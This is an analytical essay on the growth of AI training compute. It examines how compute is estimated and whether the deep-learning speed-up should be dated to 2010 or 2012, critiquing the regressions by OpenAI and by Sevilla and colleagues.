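# When training compute sped up: dating the deep-learning break and testing the large-scale trend

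## Training compute and the first studies that put the break in 2012

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. From the 1950s to about 2010, the training compute of notable systems doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as the density of transistors on a chip (Moore's law). Growth then became several times faster as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over much of the field.

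The main studies agree that growth in training compute sped up but differ on when. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) and its 2019 addendum put the change in 2012. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues preferred 2010, based on a dataset of 123 systems. They also claimed that from late 2015 a group of very large systems followed a separate trend, far above the rest. They acknowledged that their results barely change whether the fast period starts in 2010 or 2012, and that they first picked out the very large systems by eye, then chose a numerical threshold to match.

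### Counting the operations

The figure covers only the final training run. Developers usually train a system several times beforehand to find good settings, and papers seldom report those runs, so the total compute used can be much larger. Training compute is a total number of operations, whereas the figure chip makers advertise, in FLOP per second, is a speed. OpenAI chose the total for a single system over chip speed or data-centre capacity because it thought that total was the most likely to track how capable the best systems are.

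What counts as training compute is not always clear. In Neural Architecture Search, a 2017 method, a program tries out thousands of network designs, and OpenAI counted the training of all 12,800 candidates. That makes sense because the search was the point of the work, but the total is a different quantity from the single training run OpenAI counted for other systems.

Most papers do not state their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it. OpenAI used two methods, which Sevilla and colleagues later adopted. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in September 2012, shows how both methods work.

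One way is to count operations from the design of the network. Sending one image through AlexNet (a forward pass) takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which is two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's weights. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Each layer has to compute one gradient for its weights and another for its inputs, and each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass did. The two passes together therefore cost three forward passes. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so:

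1.2 million images × 90 × 0.75 billion steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

(That is OpenAI's figure. The rounded inputs multiply out to slightly more, 4.9 × 10¹⁷.)

The other way starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers wrote that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), chips with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second each. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because the chips spend time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation:

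2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two answers differ by about 6%, less than one should expect. When Epoch AI ran both methods on a few systems, the results differed by up to a factor of 1.7, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, which ranged from 30% to 75% in Epoch AI's own single-GPU tests. Epoch AI recommends counting operations wherever the network's design allows it.

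Some estimates need rougher guesses. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system, OpenAI started with the compute for a training run on a smaller dataset. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed roughly 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32. Today's databases label such guesses. In *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's current database, a "confident" estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one a factor of 31.

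OpenAI published its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or a little under 10²⁰ FLOP. Training AlexNet took 0.0054 or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, depending on the estimation method.

### Trend lines and growth rates

Training compute spans so many orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOM) that analysts plot its logarithm against the publication date. Steady exponential growth then looks like a straight line. A log-linear fit is the straight line that runs closest to the points, usually in the sense that the squared vertical distances add up to the smallest total:

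log₁₀ C = a + b·t

Here C is training compute in FLOP and t is the date in years. The slope b is the growth rate in OOM per year, 10ᵇ is the yearly growth factor, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ b, or about 3.6 ÷ b. Studies differ in which of these three they report, so it helps to see the main figures side by side.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOM per year | Source and period |
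|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | OpenAI, from 2012 |
| 5.6 months | 4.4× | 0.64 | Sevilla and colleagues, 2010 to 2022 |
| 21.3 months | 1.5× | 0.17 | Sevilla and colleagues, 1952 to 2009 |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | OpenAI, addendum, 1959 to 2012 |

Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language systems since 2020 at fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOM, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues round their slow slope to 0.2 OOM a year, which taken literally would mean a doubling every 18 months instead of every 21.3.

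Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies training compute by about 200,000, compared with about 1,700 for a doubling time of 5.6 months. The choice of rate therefore affects forecasts. A 2022 report by Lohn and Musser, as summarised by Sevilla and colleagues, projected training costs from the 3.4-month rate and concluded that such growth could not last.

The slope also depends on which systems are in the sample, and the bootstrap estimates how much it would vary with different ones. The analyst draws n systems at random from a dataset of n, putting each back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then fits the line again, records the slope and repeats the process many times. Sevilla and colleagues repeated it 1,000 times, each time also multiplying every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the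 estimates. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting slopes.

Such an interval accounts for random sampling and noise in the figures, but not for bias in the choice of systems, because every resample comes from the same list. If the analyst fixed the year of the break beforehand, the interval also leaves out uncertainty about that year.

### Kinks, jumps and the choice of a date

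A trend can break with a kink, where the slope changes but the level does not, or with a jump, where the level shifts at once and the slope may stay the same. Systems built just after a kink use about as much compute as those built just before it, and the difference from the old trend grows over the following years. Sevilla and colleagues saw no discontinuity between 2010 and 2012, which makes the deep-learning break a kink. By their account, the very large systems of late 2015 started two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend, which looks much more like a jump.

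A change in the growth rate of training compute is hard to date. One year after the doubling time falls from two years to 5.6 months, a system on the new trend uses only about three times the compute that the old trend would predict. Systems published within weeks of each other can differ by far more. An image-recognition network that Zeiler and Fergus described in November 2013 took 0.0062 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate. The variational autoencoder, an influential method for generating images, was published that December and took less than 0.0000055, over a thousand times less. With that much variation, detecting the change requires either many systems or several years of data.

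An analyst can impose a break date by choosing a year for reasons outside the data, splitting the data there and fitting a line to each side. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the date by fitting two lines for each candidate year and keeping the year with the smallest total squared error. An imposed date may well be right, but a good fit on both sides of it is not evidence for that year over nearby years unless someone has also tested those years as breaks.

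### Where the year 2012 came from

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute* on OpenAI's website on 16 May 2018. Their chart shows 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from December 2017. Training compute doubles every 3.4 months along the trend line. It grew by a factor of more than 300,000 over the period, whereas Moore's law, with a two-year doubling, would have given a factor of 7. The first version of the post, whose wording AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, preserved, gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth partly to faster chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

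Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, came with enough information to estimate compute, and used a lot of compute for their time. Because of the last condition, the chart tracks big training runs rather than typical ones. The same post lists six important results that used modest compute and leaves them out of the fit. One is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language systems, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017. That is about 16 times AlexNet's compute after nearly five years, or a doubling every 14 months. Two points don't establish a trend, but the contrast suggests that the 3.4-month doubling time depends a good deal on the choice of systems.

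OpenAI's post also divides the history into four periods by hardware. Before 2012, few people used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, specialised chips and new ways of splitting up the work allowed training runs to use even more compute. So the 2012 date came from when GPUs caught on. The compute figures could not have shown a change in trend that year, because the chart had none from before AlexNet.

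In November 2019, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote the addendum, which added older results starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten of these older papers, while the addendum's chart labels eleven results, including NETtalk, TD-Gammon and LeNet-5. Compute in this older group doubled about every two years. A summary table in Sevilla and colleagues extends that doubling period to 2018, presumably by mistake, since their own text and the addendum both end it in 2012. Sastry and colleagues concluded that the history has two distinct eras, with the change in 2012.

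The older figures are rough. Early computers varied a lot in design and many papers left out details of the set-up, so Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude. The speed-up is still clear, because even a tenfold error could not explain the difference between a factor of 7 and a factor of 300,000.

The date is more sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. If all the older estimates are ten times too low, correcting them raises the slow line by one OOM and moves its crossing with the fast line later by 1 ÷ (1.06 − 0.15), or about 1.1 years. With the gentler slope that Sevilla and colleagues found for the fast line, the shift is 1 ÷ (0.64 − 0.15), or about two years, which is the whole gap between 2010 and 2012. Errors that vary from system to system would partly cancel, but an error shared by all the older estimates, such as a wrong guess about how efficiently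 old machines ran, could shift the date in this way.

A simpler problem, which better estimates would not fix, is that neither post tested any other year for the break. Amodei and Hernandez began with AlexNet, so their line could not start before 2012. Sastry and colleagues then added systems from earlier years, up to 2012. The two datasets meet at AlexNet, so fitting one line to each puts the break there regardless of the surrounding points. A line from 1959 to 2010 and another from 2010 to 2018 might have fit just as well.

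A different break date could even put some systems in a different era. The addendum's chart includes a neural network that broke the record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. It appears to be the 2010 network by Cireşan and colleagues that Sevilla and colleagues discuss. The addendum places it in the slow era, but a break at 2010 would put it at the very start of the fast era. The slow era has only ten or eleven systems covering more than fifty years, so moving one or two at the end can affect the fitted trend.

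Sastry and colleagues dated the start of the fast trend to "~2012" and said that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone. Later accounts tended to omit the tilde.

### Larger samples in 2021

According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems to OpenAI's data in 2021 and found that growth had stalled after the 2018 post. GPT-3, the language system that used the most compute in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that had led in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown about 550-fold in the 31 months between the two publications. Sevilla and colleagues put the implied doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years.

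A comparison of two record holders is weak evidence about a trend. If AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its year, the same stall would appear even if nothing had changed among other developers. The finding still matters for dating the break. OpenAI's line is steep partly because it stops in 2017. Adding data from later, flatter years would make it shallower, and a shallower line through the same midpoint is higher at its left end, so it would tend to meet the slow trend at an earlier date.

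Lennart Heim refitted the trends with a larger sample in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts he wrote under Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative. His sample had 57 systems from 1957 to 2021, including OpenAI's. His criteria were looser than OpenAI's. A system needed an important publication, many citations, or a record on a common benchmark, but it did not need high compute.

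Heim found that training compute doubled every 18.0 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. A single trend fitted to all 57 systems gives a doubling time of 11.5 months, which matches neither period. For the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, he found a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is close to OpenAI's original 3.4, partly because his sample contains the same systems. The 3.6-month result suggests that the slower figure of 6.2 months comes mostly from the 28 systems released after AlphaZero. Only three systems in the dataset, AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3, used more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

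Heim warned that the dataset was incomplete and the selection ambiguous. In a later discussion, where he posted as lennart, he explained that the 6.2-month figure excluded outliers and that including every system raised it to around 7 months. That one or two systems could change the figure this much suggests the estimates were not very firm.

Heim's larger sample added no new evidence about the date of the break, because he took 2012 from OpenAI. He described AlexNet as the first publication to use GPUs for training, a claim that he and his co-authors contradicted the following year. The public dataset behind his chart kept growing, and by early 2022 Sevilla and colleagues had enough systems to fit the trend twice, once with the break at 2010 and once with it at 2012.

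## Regressions on 123 systems with the break set at 2010 or at 2012

The dataset that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 has more than twice as many systems as Heim's and runs from 1952 to early 2022. The regressions show a large speed-up whether the break is set at 2010 or 2012. They are much less useful for choosing between the two dates, because only 7 of the 117 systems included change sides when the break moves.

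### What counted as a milestone

To enter the dataset, a system had to have an explicit learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or use in a notable setting. In the comments on the paper's announcement on the online forum LessWrong, Sevilla gave deployment in the Bing search engine as an example of the last test. Unlike OpenAI in 2018, Sevilla and colleagues did not require high compute. They found candidates in literature reviews, earlier datasets, lists of benchmark results and the most cited papers of leading conferences, and took suggestions.

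Citations take years to build up, so the authors relied on their own judgement of importance for systems from 2020 onwards. Going by the labels on their chart, these make up more than a third of the systems since 2010.

They also removed systems with unusually low compute. They gave each system a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between its log compute and the mean for systems published around the same time, and dropped anything below −2. "Around the same time" means within 1.5 years in one part of the paper and within two years in another. They had first picked the outliers by eye and then chose a threshold that would catch them. Many of these systems came from fairly new fields, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. They kept high outliers because they were interested in the systems that pushed compute upwards. Removing only low outliers raises the fast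 trend, but only a little, because it affects just a handful of systems among a hundred.

The number of systems varies within the paper. The text lists five low outliers, which leaves 118 of the 123, as on the chart in the LessWrong post. In the revised version of March 2022, a caption gives seven outliers, the main charts show 121 systems, and the regressions add up to 117. The four-system difference between the charts and the regressions seems to lie among the recent systems. Of the 121 charted systems, 102 date from 2010 or later and 19 are older, and the regression for the slow period also has 19. Adding or removing four recent systems would hardly change the slope.

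The dataset later grew into a public database, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, now covers more than 3,700 systems.

### The two pairs of lines

The table gives the results for all systems, without separating out the very large ones. The last column shows what the paper calls the "scale" of each trend.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | R² | Scale, start to end (FLOP) |
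|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Break at 2010** | | | | |
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 0.77 | 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) | 0.70 | 1 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² |
| **Break at 2012** | | | | |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 0.83 | 1 × 10⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) | 0.58 | 1 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10²² |

The speed-up is far too large to be sampling noise. Even if we take the fastest growth within the interval for the slow period and the slowest within the interval for the fast period, compute grew more than twice as fast after the break as before it, whether the break is set at 2010 or 2012. Leaving out the very large systems does not change the post-break doubling time for either year.

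The paper's text gives a doubling time of 4 to 9 months for the fast period, a wider range than either row in the table. That range comes from a summary table. The end points listed beside it match a line that stops around 2015, so the range probably describes a shorter period.

R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. With the later break, it falls from 0.70 to 0.58 for the fast period and rises from 0.77 to 0.83 for the slow period. Neither change is good evidence for or against the 2012 break, because the rows cover different sets of systems. R² also tends to fall when the period gets shorter, even if the systems lie just as close to the line, because there is less growth for the line to account for. A rough tally of the dates on the chart suggests that dropping the seven earliest systems cuts the variance of the publication dates by a little over a third.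 On its own, this would lower R² from 0.70 to about 0.59, almost exactly the reported value, so the systems scatter around the line about as much as before.

A fair test would compare the total squared error for the two break years over all 117 systems, but Sevilla and colleagues do not report it. In their online summary of the paper, they put the start of the fast period "somewhere between 2010 and 2012". They used 2010 as the default for historical reasons, mainly because researchers were already training deep networks on GPUs before AlexNet.

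### The seven systems that change sides

Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 increases the number of systems in the slow period by seven, from 19 to 26. The chart of systems since 2010 labels every point, so readers can identify the seven.

Four of them date from 2010: a feedforward network by Glorot and Bengio, the digit-reading network by Cireşan and colleagues, and two language systems by Mikolov and colleagues. The chart has none from 2011. The next three, all from 2012, are another image-recognition network by Cireşan and colleagues in February, a network that Hinton and colleagues used in July to introduce dropout (a way of making networks generalise better), and AlexNet in September.

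This is odd, because a break at the start of 2012 should move only the four systems from 2010. Moving seven means that the break fell at the end of 2012, which puts AlexNet, the system that made 2012 the usual date, in the slow period. Another table in the paper supports this reading, because it counts 93 systems from AlexNet onwards, more than the 91 that supposedly go back to January 2012. The regressions labelled "2012" therefore seem to start the fast period about a year late.

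Even with the labels corrected, the seven systems would not be enough to tell whether the break came in 2010 or 2012. The publication dates since 2010 have a standard deviation of about three years, so a slope of 0.645 OOM a year accounts for a spread of about 1.9 OOM. An R² of 0.70 then implies that systems typically lie about 1.3 OOM from the line, a factor of nearly 20. Only the four systems from 2010 change sides when the break moves from the start of 2010 to the start of 2012. In that year the slow and fast lines are only about 1 OOM apart, which is less than a single system's typical distance from the line.

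AlexNet is easier to place. It used roughly 800 times the compute found by extending the pre-2010 trend to September 2012, which is about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and it lies within a factor of ten of the fast line. But AlexNet falls in the fast period whether the break is set at 2010 or at 2012, so it does not help to choose between the two dates.

### Where the fitted lines cross

The two lines in each pair come from separate regressions, so they need not meet at the break. If the break was a kink with no jump, as the authors believe, they should meet there. Finding where they meet is therefore another way to check the date, and it uses all the systems rather than just the few between 2010 and 2012. Sevilla and colleagues did not do this calculation. The version below is a rough check using only the rounded values in the table.

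It needs the height of each line at the break. The "scale" column should give these heights if its two numbers are the ends of the fitted line. To check whether they are, one can multiply each slope by the length of its period and compare the result with the growth between the two numbers.

For the 2010 break, the match is very good:

- slow period: 0.170 OOM a year × 58 years = 9.8 OOM, and from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ is also 9.8 OOM
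- fast period: 0.645 OOM a year × 12.1 years = 7.8 OOM, and from 1 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² is also 7.8 OOM

The labelled dates fit less well for the 2012 break. The slow line should rise by 11.1 OOM and the fast line by 6.4, but the column implies 11.5 and 5.8. Both discrepancies shrink to within rounding error if the break fell at the end of 2012, as the count of systems also suggested.

The distance from the break back to the crossing is the gap between the lines at the break divided by the difference in their slopes:

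years before the break = log₁₀(start of fast line ÷ end of slow line) ÷ (b₂ − b₁)

Here b₁ is the slow slope and b₂ the fast one. For the 2010 break, the fast line starts at 1 × 10¹⁵ and the slow line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴, a gap of 0.70 OOM:

0.70 ÷ (0.645 − 0.170) ≈ 1.5 years, or mid-2008

For the 2012 break, the gap is 1.52 OOM:

1.52 ÷ (0.634 − 0.184) ≈ 3.4 years

Counting back from the start of 2012, the date in the label, also puts the crossing in mid-2008. Counting back from the end of 2012 puts it in mid-2009. In every case the lines cross before the year chosen for the break, so a change in slope without a jump does not exactly fit either date. Compute would have to jump fivefold at a 2010 break and more than thirtyfold at a 2012 break.

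These crossing dates are not precise. Rounding alone can move them by about half a year, and sampling error matters more. Most of the fast-period systems are from 2017 or later, far from the break, so the height of the fast line at its 2010 end has a standard error of about 0.4 OOM. The slow line is even less certain because it is fitted to only 19 systems. A fivefold jump in 2010 could easily be noise, but a thirtyfold jump at the end of 2012 is less likely to be. If the trend changed slope without a jump, the calculation is therefore slight evidence for a date around 2010 over one at the end of 2012. It gives no reason to prefer 2010 to 2008 or 2009.

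### How biases in the data could shift the date

Commenting on the LessWrong announcement, StellaAthena objected that a slightly different sample of papers might lead to very different conclusions. Sevilla replied that they had tried excluding different papers and that their conclusions had not changed much, though he agreed that the dataset was biased in many ways.

The objection has little force against the speed-up itself. The two slopes differ by 0.475 OOM a year, which adds up to 5.7 OOM over the 12 years from 2010. For selection alone to produce that difference, the authors would have had to favour high-compute systems more strongly each year, until the effect reached a factor of about 500,000 by 2022.

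A change in the mix of fields does not explain it either. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends from 2009 onwards and found doubling times of 6.0 months for vision, 4.8 for language and 6.8 for a group of smaller fields. Games are the exception, with only 13 systems and no consistent trend. (The choice of 2009 brings in yet another starting year, and the authors did not estimate that one from the data either.)

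The date is much easier to shift. An error of half an order of magnitude in the height of one line relative to the other moves the crossing by about a year, and several of the biases the paper describes could be that large.

They expect that a much larger sample would contain more low-compute, little-cited experiments, especially from recent decades, because older ones are harder to find. Adding many from the 1990s and 2000s would flatten the slow line and lower its right-hand end, which would move the crossing earlier. Adding low-compute experiments from after 2010 would lower the start of the fast line and move the crossing later. Which effect would be larger depends on how many of each are missing, and nobody has counted them.

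The subjective choice of recent systems has a similarly uncertain effect. Sevilla and colleagues think that their sample contains too many large, recent systems and that this makes their doubling times too long, because compute for the largest systems has grown more slowly. If so, the fitted line is too shallow and starts too high, and the true crossing would be later than calculated. But if they favoured large systems most in the final years, when they relied on their own judgement, the line would be too steep and the true crossing would be earlier.

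The dataset also covers mainly academic papers in English. The authors consider the language a minor problem because most published research is in English. The lack of closed commercial systems and of papers that leave out the training time is more serious. These omissions would affect the break date if they became more or less common around 2010, which cannot be checked from the dataset.

Errors in the compute estimates may matter more for the date, because some of them fall almost entirely on one side of the break. Sevilla and colleagues say in a footnote to their summary that they often assumed GPUs ran at 10% of their peak speed, whereas OpenAI had assumed 33%. They often guessed the chip from the year of publication when a paper did not name the GPU and its authors could not help. These assumptions affect only systems trained on GPUs, nearly all of which are in the fast period. If 10%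 was too low by a factor of three throughout, the fast line should be about half an OOM higher and the crossing about a year earlier. Guessing the chip from the year also builds the general improvement in hardware into the estimates, whatever chip the developers used.

The confidence intervals do not account for this, because the bootstrap varied each estimate independently. The noise it added has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM, compared with a scatter of about 1.3 OOM among the systems, so it hardly widens the intervals.

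### A gradual speed-up

Setting the break at either 2010 or 2012 assumes that growth changed at a particular moment. Growth might instead have sped up gradually over several years, in which case no single year would be the right break date.

There is a precedent in the history of hardware. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six long series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Each consists only of record performances, meaning results that beat everything before them. Earlier work had treated all six as exponentials with a constant growth rate. Nagy and his co-authors compared that description with three others:

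- a power function, whose doubling time shrinks steadily as time passes
- a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially
- two exponentials joined at a break, with the year of the break estimated from the data

The last of these is a change in slope without a jump, and its year was not chosen in advance, unlike the break years in the 2022 regressions. The analysis also accounted for the tendency of records close together in time to deviate from the trend in the same direction.

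Nagy and colleagues could reject constant exponential growth for all six series, but they could not tell whether the growth rate had changed suddenly or gradually. They compared the alternatives using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The two joined exponentials scored better than the power function in five of the six series, but by margins they considered too small to be conclusive. They declined to interpret the estimated break years as technological revolutions, and quoted a warning that people who choose their segments after seeing the data can tell almost any story.

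These series measure what machines could do, whereas training compute also depends on how many machines developers used and for how long. The results are therefore not evidence that training compute followed a smooth curve, but they show how hard it is to tell a kink from a gradual change, even with more than a century of data.

The problem is worse for training compute, because individual systems vary so much. Suppose the growth rate rose along an S-shaped curve from 0.17 to 0.645 OOM a year, with its midpoint at the start of 2010 and 80% of the rise between mid-2005 and mid-2014. The resulting compute trend would be at most 0.66 OOM above a trend with a sharp kink at 2010, and the gap would be largest at the midpoint. That is about half the typical distance between a system and the trend. The chart shows only seven systems from 2010 to 2012, far too few to detect such a difference.

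A speed-up that never levelled off fits the data less well, because there is no sign that doubling times kept getting shorter after 2010. Across all systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months for 2010 to 2016 and 6.7 months for 2016 to 2022. The intervals overlap, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown, but growth clearly did not speed up again by nearly as much as it had around 2010. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that compute for the largest systems had been growing more slowly since about 2018. If the change was gradual, it was probably over by the mid-2010s.

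## Historical evidence that deep learning began before AlexNet

The regressions fit about equally well with either date, so Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the field. In an appendix, they argue that AlexNet was less new than its reputation suggests. It was a large network, trained on GPUs, that beat the established methods, but several earlier systems had some or all of these features.

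Their case for 2010 has three parts:

- Researchers were already commonly using GPUs to train large systems.
- A few deep networks had achieved highly competitive results.
- Speech researchers took up deep learning at some point between 2009 and 2012.

The original papers support most of the examples, though not the claim that GPU training was common. But the examples show when a method appeared, and growth in compute did not necessarily change at that time.

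### GPU training before AlexNet

The earliest example is from 2005, when Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained small two-layer networks on a GPU. A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard did the same with a convolutional network, the type of image-recognition network that AlexNet later used. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes the speed-ups from this early work as relatively modest. Programming was also awkward, because researchers had to rewrite their calculations as graphics operations until Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs, in 2007.

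Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) soon reported larger gains in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. A four-layer network with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) took about a day to train on a GPU instead of several weeks on a dual-core processor. In tests on single layers of different sizes, the GPU was 12 to 72 times faster. The largest layers gained the most because big matrix multiplications make better use of a GPU's many cores. GPUs therefore gave researchers a reason to build larger networks, in addition to speeding up the training of existing ones.

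But Raina and colleagues complained that slow training was forcing researchers to work with small networks, and the four recent deep belief networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. A year later, Cireşan and colleagues were still asking why there was no literature on training really big plain networks for digit recognition. OpenAI's 2018 post also described GPU use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. The appendix names about half a dozen GPU papers, one of them on support-vector machines, a different kind of classifier. These papers show that the technique worked, but they are too few to show that it was common by 2010.

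### Size, depth and results

Sevilla and colleagues point out that Raina's network was at least as large as AlexNet. For depth, they compare AlexNet's eight layers with the 2010 networks by Cireşan and colleagues, which had up to nine hidden layers (those between input and output). AlexNet's eight layers include the output layer, so it has only seven hidden layers, which slightly strengthens their case.

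However, the best of the five networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained on MNIST had only five hidden layers. It broke the record by misreading 0.35% of the test digits, while the deepest network, with nine layers, misread 0.44%. The record-breaking network was also fairly small, with 12 million weights.

The network set the record by a small margin, misreading 35 of 10,000 digits where the best earlier method had misread 39. Chance alone would make a count of 35 vary by about six from one test set to another. More strikingly, a plain network with a decades-old training algorithm could match or beat much more elaborate methods if it trained for long enough. Training took 114.5 hours on one graphics card. Cireşan and colleagues measured a 40-fold speed-up over an ordinary processor, on which the same run would have taken about six months.

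Mikolov's language system won by a clearer margin. *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) used a network that reads text word by word to help a speech recogniser choose between possible transcripts. On a test based on the *Wall Street Journal*, it cut word errors by about 18% compared with a standard language model trained on the same text. On a harder test, it cut them by about 5%, even though the standard model had much more training text. Sevilla and colleagues count this network as deep, but it had only one hidden layer and is deep only in the sense that it carries information forward from each word to the next.

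None of these examples up to 2010 clearly had everything that made AlexNet notable. Raina and colleagues mainly reported training speed, Cireşan's record-breaking network was small, and Mikolov's was shallow.

The gap narrowed over the next two years. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on two sets of object images and matched the MNIST record. The work used graphics cards of the same generation as AlexNet's, including the same model, the GTX 580. By March, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) had lowered the MNIST error to 0.31% by averaging the outputs of several networks.

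Their most convincing win came later that year, in a traffic-sign recognition contest. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the winning group of networks misread 0.56% of the signs, while people misread 1.19%. The closest rival, also a neural network, made three times as many errors as the winner, and the best non-neural method made six times as many. Schmidhuber was one of the winners, so he had a reason to present the result favourably, but the organisers supplied the human error rate.

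An improved version of the traffic-sign system followed in February 2012. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports training 25 networks for 37 hours on four GPUs. That is 148 GPU-hours, compared with about 264 for AlexNet seven months later. If the GPUs were similar, the traffic-sign system probably used more than half as much compute as AlexNet.

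These results show that AlexNet had close predecessors, but the strongest date from 2011 and 2012. The results are therefore better evidence against a sudden start with AlexNet than for a start in 2010.

### Agreement among speech researchers

Speech recognition is the appendix's best evidence of adoption, because it covers the views of a whole subfield. In 2009, Deng, Yu and Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech and suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its main problems. In 2012, Hinton and co-authors reported that the four leading speech laboratories of the time all expected major advances from deep learning. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that this view became dominant between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's win in September.

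The workshop shows mainly that its organisers were hopeful. The statement from the four laboratories is much better evidence of agreement, but it comes at the end of the period. Together they place the change within about three years and give no particular reason to choose 2010 over 2011.

Agreement about a method is also weak evidence about compute. In Epoch AI's table of notable systems since 2010, the first classed as speech is from December 2012. Speech researchers may well have changed their minds before AlexNet, but the table cannot show whether their training runs also grew then.

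### Compute in the years around AlexNet

The same table can still be used to compare the systems central to the argument. The last column below shows each system's compute divided by the amount expected if the pre-2010 trend estimated by Sevilla and colleagues had continued.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to the slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolov's language network (RNN LM) | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | about 200 |
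| Cireşan's image network (High Performance CNN) | July 2011 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | about 70 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 800 |

AlexNet used about nine times as much compute as Mikolov's network and 18 times as much as Cireşan's. All three are far above the old, slow trend, so large training runs clearly existed before AlexNet. But these systems are hand-picked, and the other four from 2010 in the table used between 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at most about six times the trend. That is hardly a departure, given how widely systems scatter around it. Mikolov's network was an exception for its year, and no later system in the table used more compute until June 2012.

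The evidence from 2011 better supports an early date. The 2022 paper's chart had no systems from that year, but Epoch AI's newer table has five. Four of them used between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly 65 to 135 times the slow trend. Three of these came from IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Cireşan worked, and the other from the University of Toronto, where Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton would build AlexNet. Compute for notable systems had therefore risen above the old trend by 2011, but the evidence comes from two laboratories.

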